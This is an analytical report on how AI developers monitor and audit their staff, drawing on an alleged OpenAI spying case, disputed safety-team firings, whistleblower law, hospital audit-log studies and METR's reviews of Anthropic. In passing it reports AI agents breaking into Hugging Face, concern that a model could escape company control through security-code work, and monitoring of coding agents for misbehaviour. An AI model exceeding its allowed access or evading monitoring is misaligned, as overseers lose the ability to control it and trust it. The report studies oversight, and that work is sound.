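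Judge Alex Tse initially kept Alfozan in custody, then granted him $1 million bail on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In its motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) summarises both filings). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

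### Staff who wanted tighter security

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

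Their main complaint was that any one employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, because a thief would have had to know where to look, but an AI agent can now search that much code quickly. OpenAI replied that it holds its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, that the repository doesn't contain the model weights, and that it invests heavily in defence against insiders.

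According to one of Reuters' sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, well before anyone found the recorder. That is a large commitment for a company racing its competitors, and it suggests that the complaints were plausible.

Lab staff don't always resist controls, and at OpenAI some spent years asking for more. The sources are few and unnamed, and people who left dissatisfied may be overrepresented among them. The concerns Reuters describes were about what staff could access and about security reviews that OpenAI had not done regularly. An engineer can favour locking the repository and still object to anyone reading her messages. A developer looking for measures its staff will support should probably start with limits on access, which also avoid most of the base-rate problem.

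### Tracing a leak

A leak investigation begins with something that has already happened, so the ChatGPT-based search that OpenAI reportedly runs on Slack, email and documents is more sensible than a search for people who might leak one day. OpenAI engineers have presented the design of an internal agent that answers questions using Slack messages and Google Docs, which The Decoder describes as a possible clue to how the search works. Nobody has confirmed that the agent and the search are related.

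The method narrows the list of suspects by combining access lists. Suppose an article contains details from three documents that 400, 300 and 250 people could open, and only 12 people appear on all three lists. The source may well be one of the 12. But the source may also have heard about the third document from a colleague, or there may have been two sources, and in either case all 12 could be innocent. If the company then studies their phone records and travel, it is quite likely to find something odd about at least one.

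Such a list also can't show why someone talked to a reporter. One employee may have passed on a product plan for money, and another may have described a safety problem that her managers had ignored. A company has a legitimate interest in finding the first employee, but it often strongly wants to find the second too. People outside the security team are best placed to tell the two cases apart, because the security team's job is to find the source. When a leak concerns safety, a sensible rule would require advance approval for the search from a lawyer or director who doesn't report to the managers being criticized.

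### Three dismissals

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

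OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it has not disclosed what the violations were.

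Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, under policies the company was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation.

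Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other critics of the company, treats the dismissals as a warning to anyone who shares information with an evaluator. That reading may be right, but it depends on the researchers' accounts, and OpenAI has not linked its decision to METR.

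The dispute over Wang is the most specific. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access to help with recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked IT to remove it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking which was which. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

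A log that recorded only who opened the message would not show whether Wang was prying or had clicked on the wrong line. Other records could distinguish the two much better. Her first request for IT to remove her access should be dated, and the mail system may show whether she searched for the message or simply opened the next one in the list. It should also be easy to establish how long she took to tell the executive after opening it. If these records support her account, the more serious failure was leaving her access in place after she had asked to lose it, which an insider-threat programme should prevent. If they don't, OpenAI has a much stronger case than it has made in public.

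Neither side has said that monitoring staff led to any of the dismissals. Wang says the executive learned about the email because she reported it. This matters for a just culture, because colleagues who believe she lost her job over a mistake she reported will hesitate to report their own. OpenAI may have had other grounds, and employers have good reasons not to publish personnel files. But it could let someone independent read the evidence and say whether it supports the decision, which seems worth the trouble in a dispute between a company and its safety staff.

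### Does surveillance silence people?

The researchers claim that their dismissals have made the remaining staff less willing to speak up. They know their former colleagues well, but they were writing from outside the company and had an obvious interest in making that claim. No one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after October.

Research elsewhere makes some chilling effect plausible. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views of them fell suddenly after June 2013, when the press began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so at least some of the lost readers were probably avoiding something innocent. Public interest in terrorism could have fallen for other reasons, but Penney's comparison with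 other groups of articles makes that explanation less likely.

In an experiment that Elizabeth Stoycheff published in 2016, some participants saw a reminder that the government could monitor what they did online, and then said whether they would speak up about a political question on Facebook. Among participants who thought surveillance was justified, those who felt more watched were less willing to voice an opinion that they believed most people disagreed with. If the same holds at work, supporting monitoring does little to protect people from its chilling effect, and even the engineers who asked OpenAI for stricter security might become more careful about what they say.

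Both studies concern governments and the public. A researcher who challenges a colleague at an AI lab is known by name, has a manager and often has a duty to object, so the effect could be much larger or smaller there. Silence is also common where nobody is being monitored. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. They mostly feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and ending surveillance would not remove those fears.

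This suggests that punishment probably silences people more than logging does. An employee who has accepted for years that her company stores her messages may change what she writes the day after a respected colleague is dismissed. If the company doesn't explain what the colleague did, she can't tell whether she is doing the same thing, so the safest course is to avoid anything that might be similar. The three researchers made this point, and it applies even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. A company can't always explain a dismissal, but it can publish the rule. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would take it very little effort.

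A company should be careful about using the number of complaints to judge whether its staff have stopped speaking up. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units found that the better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, found a similar pattern in more than a million reports from nearly a thousand American companies. Companies whose staff used internal reporting channels more often later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them.

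These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. They are still another reason not to welcome a drop in reports. A lab could also use an anonymous survey to ask staff directly whether they have held back a safety concern.

OpenAI has one public baseline for its employees' willingness to speak openly. According to the letter, 394 employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which called for the ability to slow down AI development. That is an impressive number, given that the view they signed might cost their employer money. If far fewer sign the next such letter, fear would be one possible explanation, but the letter's content and timing could also explain the drop.

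### Whom may a worried employee tell?

The law gives AI staff some protection, but how much depends heavily on who they are and whom they tell. SB 53 imposes duties on developers covering security and internal use, and it also protects certain employees in California. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not punish them for doing so. An employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

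These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Those staff are protected only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Disclosures to journalists and outside evaluators aren't covered, so a researcher who tells METR more than her company has authorised can't rely on this part of the act, even if she has good reasons. This gap matters because oversight increasingly depends on what staff tell evaluators.

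Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous way to report internally, give those who report monthly updates on the inquiry, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons.

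An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on older law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be illegal conduct to the government or to someone at the company who can deal with it. If the company punishes her within 90 days, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. But the statute doesn't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is much of what worries people at AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed federal protection for a wider group of workers and for reports of AI security vulnerabilities as well as breaches of law.

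Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. But anomaly detection could still flag an employee when she copied the file she planned to disclose.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers reports inside the company and to the authorities, and sometimes public disclosure, for instance when the authorities fail to act or danger is imminent. National courts provide the remedies, so they are more useful to someone in Dublin or Paris than to most frontier researchers, who work in California.

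Monitoring logs can reveal who used an anonymous reporting channel. If the reporting form is on the company network, the software used to catch thieves could also record who opened the form at 4.10 pm. A report that arrived at 4.25 would then no longer be anonymous to anyone who could search both the logs and the reports. A developer can avoid this by having an outside firm host the channel, excluding visits to it from monitoring, and telling staff to use their own phones.

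## Do logs of model use restrain the people who use the models?

An AI developer can easily leave visits to a reporting form out of its monitoring, but it has good reasons to log how staff use its internal models. These models can write security code, run experiments and, in versions without the usual safety filters, answer questions that the public product would refuse. Nobody has published a study of whether such logs change what staff ask for. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where many people can open a patient's record without asking anyone and the computer logs each access.

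### Breaking the glass

A hospital could restrict each record to the people treating that patient, but that group often changes, as when a nurse covers for someone on another ward or a specialist gives an opinion over the phone. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes a common compromise in which some staff have almost unrestricted access and the hospital checks for misuse afterwards. The checking is slow because a security expert has to review every suspicious access, and the harm may already have happened before the review is done.

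In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) describe the log of access to patient records at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Each entry has only four main items: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. They looked for ordinary explanations of these entries, such as the patient having an appointment with the doctor who opened the record. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), this method could account for more than 94% of accesses. At a hospital with a million accesses a month, that could still leave nearly 60,000 unexplained, most of them probably innocent.

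Hospitals that do restrict access usually let clinicians override the limits in an emergency. This is called "break-the-glass" access, a name that *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* traces to breaking the glass on a fire alarm. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department, and the doctor on duty has no right to open his record. She clicks the override, gives a reason and reads about his allergies. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review. In her doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Lillian Røstad argues that overrides are needed because care is often unpredictable and, in a crisis, access to information matters more than privacy.

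In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, however, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on the override and found that staff used it too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports, apparently from the same study, that staff used the override to open about half of 100,000 patient records and that about 45% of users had used it.

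The access rules probably didn't fit the way people worked, so they learned to click through. It is very unlikely that nearly half of the users were snooping, but the routine overrides made any snooping harder to spot, because one more override looked like all the others. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, partly because it was huge and partly because staff picked standard reasons from a list or typed uninformative ones. The informative reasons were still useful, since they showed where the hospital could change its rules to reduce the need for overrides.

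AI developers could end up with the same problem if they let staff skip a restriction by typing a reason. But they can use a stricter override than hospitals, because a researcher who wants a model without safety filters can usually wait a few hours for approval, unlike a doctor with a bleeding patient. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a paper on access to sensitive data, recommends emergency accounts with no standing permissions. Several people have to approve each use, and the security team gets an immediate alert. Someone can also review every override if they are rare.

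### An email the same night

A trial at a large American academic medical center suggests that whether logging improves behaviour depends on what happens after the log records an action. Security advice has long assumed that logging improves behaviour by itself. The US standards institute NIST (1997) wrote that users are less likely to try to get round security policy if they know a log will record what they do.

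Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical staff whom their medical center's monitoring system had flagged between January and July 2018. Each had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating, without permission to see it. The center emailed 219 of them that same night to say that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

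| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again by 31 July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The system logged both groups, so logging can't explain the difference. The staff who received no email had little reason to think that anyone had noticed, and the 90 who reoffended committed 326 further violations, about 3.6 each. Of these, 88 came within ten days of the original violation and 56 came after more than 90 days. The center disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the emails worked without punishment, though the people who received them may well have feared it.

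Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the original one. The staff responsible seem to have been following the progress of someone they knew rather than browsing at random. The center's rules forbade staff to open the records of relatives, friends or coworkers without written permission, but someone checking on her father's test results may not have thought of it as a violation. The email may therefore have worked partly by teaching people the rule and partly by showing them that they were being watched. The trial can't separate these two effects.

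The study is nonrandomized according to its title, but according to its methods section the center chose at random whom to warn. If the center didn't choose at random, it may have picked people who were less likely to do it again. The description of the statistics also mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, which are irrelevant to the trial and seem to be left over from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a vendor in this field. None of this plausibly explains a gap as large as 2% versus 40%, but another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

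A bigger limitation is that everyone in the trial had already broken the rule once. Knowing about the log may have kept many other employees from ever opening a record improperly, but the trial did not include them. Among people the log had not deterred, a quick response prevented nearly all repeat violations.

### A log needs a reader

In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that someone catches a person who breaks a rule. For a log, p is the chance that someone reads the entry, times the chance that the reader recognises the violation, times the chance that the reader acts on it. If these chances are 2%, 50% and 50%, p is 0.5%. Logging twice as much does not raise any of them and may lower the first, because the same readers have more to read.

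Deterrence depends on how likely employees think they are to be caught. A nurse who gets an email a few hours after opening her neighbour's record will probably think she is almost certain to be caught next time. A quarterly review might catch the same violation, but by then she could have gone up to three months without consequences and learned to expect none.

Some countries have made sure that someone checks the logs of who opened patient records. In Sweden, all care providers must follow up their logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs* by the privacy regulator IMY. Norwegian patients can see online which hospital employees have opened their records, according to Helsenorge's *Patient records*. A patient would immediately recognize her ex-husband's new partner on the list, while a security expert might never guess the connection. Fabbri and LeFevre add that patients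 will want to know why each person opened the record, which a list of names doesn't show.

A survey of 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical center, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, fits this account. Staff who thought punishment was more certain or more severe reported a stronger intention to follow the privacy policy, and computer monitoring affected how much the certainty mattered. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than conduct, since people can easily say they intend to obey the rules. The study still recommended that hospitals monitor staff only as much as the regulations require.

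### Proposals to log internal model use

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. He would prefer real-time monitoring that allows intervention in the most urgent cases. He worries most that a model could use its work on a company's security code to escape the company's control. He judged from public materials that companies' internal AI use was largely unmonitored.

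Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give more attention to staff. They propose a template for the reports on internal use that regulators now expect, with separate parts for misbehaving models and for insiders. The part on insiders would explain:

- how the company monitors access to internal models, and whether it logs all interactions;
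- whether it looks for unusual patterns in those logs;
- roughly how many people have each kind of access, such as using a model, fine-tuning it or opening its weights;
- how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters.

These are sensible questions, but a company could answer all of them well and still have a log that restrains nobody. The hospital trial suggests adding two more: how many alerts a person looked into, and how long it took for the employee to hear about an alert. Delaney and colleagues ask for something similar, a description of how companies respond to people who cause concern. They also ask how often AI monitors miss known bad behaviour or raise false alarms, but only in the part on models.

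OpenAI says it uses an automated monitor to review its internal coding agents' work and passes worrying cases to its safety and security staff. The monitored sessions also contain employees' instructions, so the same log could show that an engineer spent an afternoon on a side project.

*The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hours in the office and Slack messages are poor measures of productivity, and that companies should look instead at what people did with their AI and what resulted. It also suggests the same records could show whether teams are following the company's strategy. This may be good business advice, but it would mean using safety logs to appraise staff.

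### Why companies may hesitate

Reviewing logs costs much more than storing them. Suppose having an AI model review a session costs a tenth as much as running the session. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on internal AI use would then pay $100 million to review every session once. It could save most of that by reviewing only sessions with its most dangerous models, although staff would soon know which models those were.

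A complete log of prompts is also worth stealing, because it would contain researchers' best ideas, failed experiments and unreleased code in one searchable place. Meta's recent leak of employee data shows how easily such a collection can become open to the whole company. Describing the safeguards publicly could also help a malicious insider get around them. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to send details of their insider controls to regulators in a confidential annex. This would let a company keep its alarm settings secret and still tell staff who reads the log and why.

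Cautious company lawyers may have a reason to prefer keeping no log, or deleting it quickly, because it could become evidence against the company. If an employee used an internal model to plan a cyberattack and the victims sued, a log showing that the company ignored a warning would be very damaging. Without a log, the company could say it hadn't known. Regulators could weaken this reason by treating a failure to log as a fault in itself.

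Privacy law is a further difficulty, especially for staff in Europe. Logs may include researchers' questions to a work model about a medical symptom or a dispute with their manager. Delaney and colleagues accept that employment and privacy law may limit a company's ability to publish even the number of people it has flagged.

### How prompts differ from patient records

A hospital's log shows that a nurse opened a patient's record at 3 pm, while a log of prompts shows what a researcher was thinking, often before she had decided whether the idea was any good. She may, for instance, try out an argument against her own team's plan. Reviewers could learn much more from her log than from the nurse's, so she has more to fear from it. The chilling effect on legitimate work should therefore be larger than in hospitals, where a nurse who avoids her neighbour's record loses nothing useful.

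Violations are also harder to recognise at a lab. The hospital's rule depends on whether the employee was treating the patient, which someone can usually check. A lab's safety researchers may spend all day trying to make a model help with dangerous tasks, because that is how they find its weaknesses, and their prompts could be identical to a malicious colleague's. Project assignments could explain most of these sessions, as appointments explain record accesses in Fabbri and LeFevre's method, but only if the lab keeps its project lists up to date.

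On the other hand, AI can read every prompt. The hospital Røstad and Edsberg studied had a log too big to audit, and the reasons staff gave for access were too vague to help. A model can compare what each user asked for with their stated reason across a million sessions. This raises the first of the three chances, that a session is reviewed, to nearly 100%. The result then depends on whether the AI recognises misuse and whether anyone acts on what it finds.

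Staff whose model use is logged may also be able to avoid the log. Some researchers at an AI developer can run models themselves, and some engineers administer the logging system. They could move their work to an unlogged model, much as bankers moved to private phones. For most staff, though, switching has a drawback that the bankers didn't face. WhatsApp carries a message as well as the bank's own system does, whereas a public model on a private laptop may be much less capable than the company's unreleased one. A log of the most capable internal model therefore restrains people most on tasks that public models can't do, where misuse would also be most dangerous.

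That argument doesn't apply to people who can open the weights or change the log. To restrain them, the company needs limits on access, a copy of the log that their own team can't alter, and a second person's approval before anyone turns logging off. Even then, the company won't be able to restrain some insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more security than it had achieved.

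### Four ways to run the log

The table gives predictions for a frontier developer that logs all use of its internal models. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to be broadly right. "Awkward prompts" are legitimate prompts that a researcher would rather her colleagues didn't see.

| Who reads the log | Minor breaches of policy | Serious misuse | Awkward prompts | Confidence |
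|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Little change | Little change, but easier to investigate afterwards | Brief caution at the start | 85% |
| Line managers | Fewer in the log, more elsewhere | Little change | Many disappear or move to other models | 75% |
| An independent team with a published purpose limit | Fewer, if the team responds quickly | Somewhat less | Few disappear while staff trust the limit | 60% |
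| AI that passes only serious cases to people | Little change | Less among staff who haven't planned around it | Few disappear, except in safety research | 50% |

The prediction that an unread log won't restrain staff for long rests mainly on the 225 hospital staff who received no email. Two in five of them broke the rule again, even though the system recorded everything they did. The police trial in Washington also supports the prediction, since near-complete recording had no clear effect on the use of force. Staff at an AI developer may be cautious for a few weeks after the announcement, but engineers will soon find out that nobody reads the log. The main uncertainty is whether an unread log deters people who have never broken a rule, which the hospital trial didn't test. The log is still somewhat useful because investigators can consult it after an incident, as they reportedly did with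 the prompts of the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder.

If line managers read the log, researchers will write prompts with their managers in mind. The factory workers Bernstein studied similarly hid useful improvements from managers, and Wolff and colleagues found more anxiety where managers could see the data. A researcher with a basic question will probably ask a public chatbot on her own phone. She may paste in confidential details to get a good answer, in which case the log will have caused a new leak. Judging by the token leaderboard at Meta, some staff will also give the model impressive tasks for show.

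Managers are also poorly placed to stop serious misuse. A manager under pressure to launch on time has little reason to object when her team skips a safety test, and in the banks some of the worst offenders were supervisors. We have good evidence from other workplaces for the direction of these effects. But nobody has studied the effect on prompts, so we don't know whether logging would eliminate a tenth of the awkward ones or most of them.

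If an independent team reviewed the logs, employees' bosses would not see them. The best evidence that this helps comes from airline pilots, whose names only a trusted gatekeeper can look up. The company would also have to follow its published limits on what the logs can be used for, because a single search of the prompt log to identify a journalist's source could destroy trust, as disputes over discipline did at four airlines.

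People can't read much of the log, however. Suppose 3,000 employees write 50 prompts a day each, and ten reviewers read 200 prompts each. The team would see 2,000 of 150,000 prompts, or about 1.3%. With random sampling, an employee who breaks the rules in a single prompt has a 1.3% chance that anyone reads it. If she does it in 50 prompts, the chance that someone reads at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0133)^50 ≈ 49%.

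Sampling is therefore reasonably good at catching repeated violations but poor at catching a single one, even when reviewers recognise every violation they read. This is why the table shows only a modest predicted drop in serious misuse.

AI can monitor every session while sending few alerts to people. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from the company's own tests, and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team could investigate properly. If the monitor had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 20 million sessions, people would have had more than 130 false alarms a day to review.

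OpenAI built those alerts to catch misbehaving models, so they are evidence that such a system is practical, but not that it changes what staff do. The best evidence about people comes from the restaurants, where theft fell after software began searching every transaction and reporting only blatant cases. Staff at an AI developer might respond similarly if they knew the company investigated every serious alert. However, the restaurant managers received weekly reports, while most lab employees might never hear of a case. The company could help by publishing how many alerts it had investigated and what came of them, without naming anyone.

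It is less clear whether people mind having software read their logs. Deng and colleagues' finding on fairness suggests that staff may prefer an AI reader to a colleague who might gossip. But staff know that a company could change what the AI treats as serious by editing a few lines of its instructions. Safety researchers have the most reason to worry, and if alerts keep interrupting their work, some will stop running the tests that trigger them.

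The AI design also lacks what worked best in the hospital. The violations there were minor, so a system that forwards only serious cases would have ignored nearly all of them. A developer could combine the two by having the AI send serious cases to the independent team and privately message the employee about minor ones the same day. No one has tested this at an AI company. In the hospital, every access that led to an email later proved to be a real violation, but a lab's software would surely be wrong more often. The AI should therefore ask the researcher what she was working on before telling her she has broken a rule.

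## Will staff and leaders co-operate with internal audit and outside evaluators?

The people who read an AI developer's prompt logs usually work for the company. Its executives set the security team's budget, choose the auditors and decide which outsiders may see what. They also decide which models to train, when to release them, and whether a safety warning is serious enough to delay a launch. The people who make the most important decisions therefore also arrange how those decisions are scrutinized. A board can take over some of this oversight, but directors get much of their information from the same executives.

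### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem took place in factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial in which some plants carried on as before and the others had a different system:

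- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians revisited a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements, which Duflo and colleagues call back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors chosen by the plants kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. English ambulance times bunched at eight minutes in much the same way. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

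Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Reported pollution therefore rose, but actual pollution fell by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, that cut would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The improvement is modest, but the researchers achieved it by changing only how the auditors worked.

The deterrence condition helps explain why the auditors became more honest. For an auditor tempted to misreport a figure, g is mostly the future business she would lose by annoying the plant. Random assignment and payment from a central fund removed that loss, since the plant could neither rehire nor drop her, and back-checks raised p. The researchers made these changes together, so nobody knows whether any one alone would have been enough.

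There are too few qualified evaluators of frontier AI to assign them at random. Back-checking would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random tenth of the first one's work, and both would know in advance that this would happen. Part of a central fund to pay evaluators already exists, because METR is funded by donations, although AI companies also give it free use of their models. But evaluators also need access, which so far only the companies can provide.

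### What internal audit would check

The company pays its internal auditors, so their independence depends mainly on whom they report to. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit whose head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. The executive would propose a plan for the next year's audits, starting from the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it.

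The auditors could examine the models, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what a model can do. They could examine the systems around the models, such as access controls, logs and alarms. Or they could examine how the company makes decisions, including whether the right people approved a release and whether the company's public statements about safety are accurate. Only the last two kinds of audit cover the conduct of staff and leaders.

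Suppose the unit checks who can use unreleased models. An auditor might read the access policy, pick 60 names from the access list and ask to see the approval for each. She might then try to log in with an account that IT should have closed, and ask engineers what they do when an approval takes too long. If she stopped after reading the policy, she would pass a company whose engineers ignored it. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures but suffered a huge breach in 2017 because it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software.

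The interviews depend most on staff co-operation. They can reveal how teams bend or bypass a procedure under pressure, which no policy document records, but they can also get an engineer into trouble. If the auditor passes names to managers, engineers will tell her less next year, just as pilots' unions left reporting programmes that they thought airlines were using for discipline. An auditor who wants candid answers about ordinary shortcuts would do well to report them by team or by type, and to name people only when she finds deliberate wrongdoing.

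Auditors who know a company well tend to be less independent of it. In-house auditors understand the company's systems and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Those who come from the safety team may end up auditing controls they helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues mention cooling-off periods. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology, needs sensitive data to leave the company, and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and can withhold the most sensitive material from them.

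Audits also go out of date. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between audits. More frequent audits take staff away from other work, including safety work, and people tire of them. Automatic checks of access lists and logs would help, but someone would then have to audit those checks.

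The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, but lets them choose its form. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide controls at frontier developers, as opposed to particular models.

### How managers lean on auditors

Reporting to the board protects auditors less than it should. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). About 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but even half those rates would be high for a job that is meant to be independent.

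Pressure on internal auditors failed at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team discovered that the company had booked billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She carried on and took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee, and within weeks the company disclosed a $3.8 billion misstatement. Sullivan's request was shrewd, because it is harder for an auditor to complain about a delay than about a refusal without sounding unreasonable.

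Managers can also influence auditors without asking them for anything. Many companies treat internal audit as a training ground for future managers, and an auditor who hopes to join a department next year has a reason to go easy on it now. Margaret Christ and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies that rotated staff through internal audit in this way had poorer financial reporting, though other differences between the companies may explain the result. The temptation would be strong at an AI developer, where research jobs usually carry more prestige and pay than audit jobs.

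### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators usually aren't seeking promotion at the company they examine. METR's reviews of Anthropic are probably the fullest public record of how a frontier developer treats an outside evaluator. METR's access has grown a great deal in a year.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its own report and answered a checklist of METR's questions, though METR could not publish the answers. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

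In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That could easily have been an innocent mistake, but outsiders can find such mistakes only by looking at the individual answers.

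Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of a later report, and had no wider access. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

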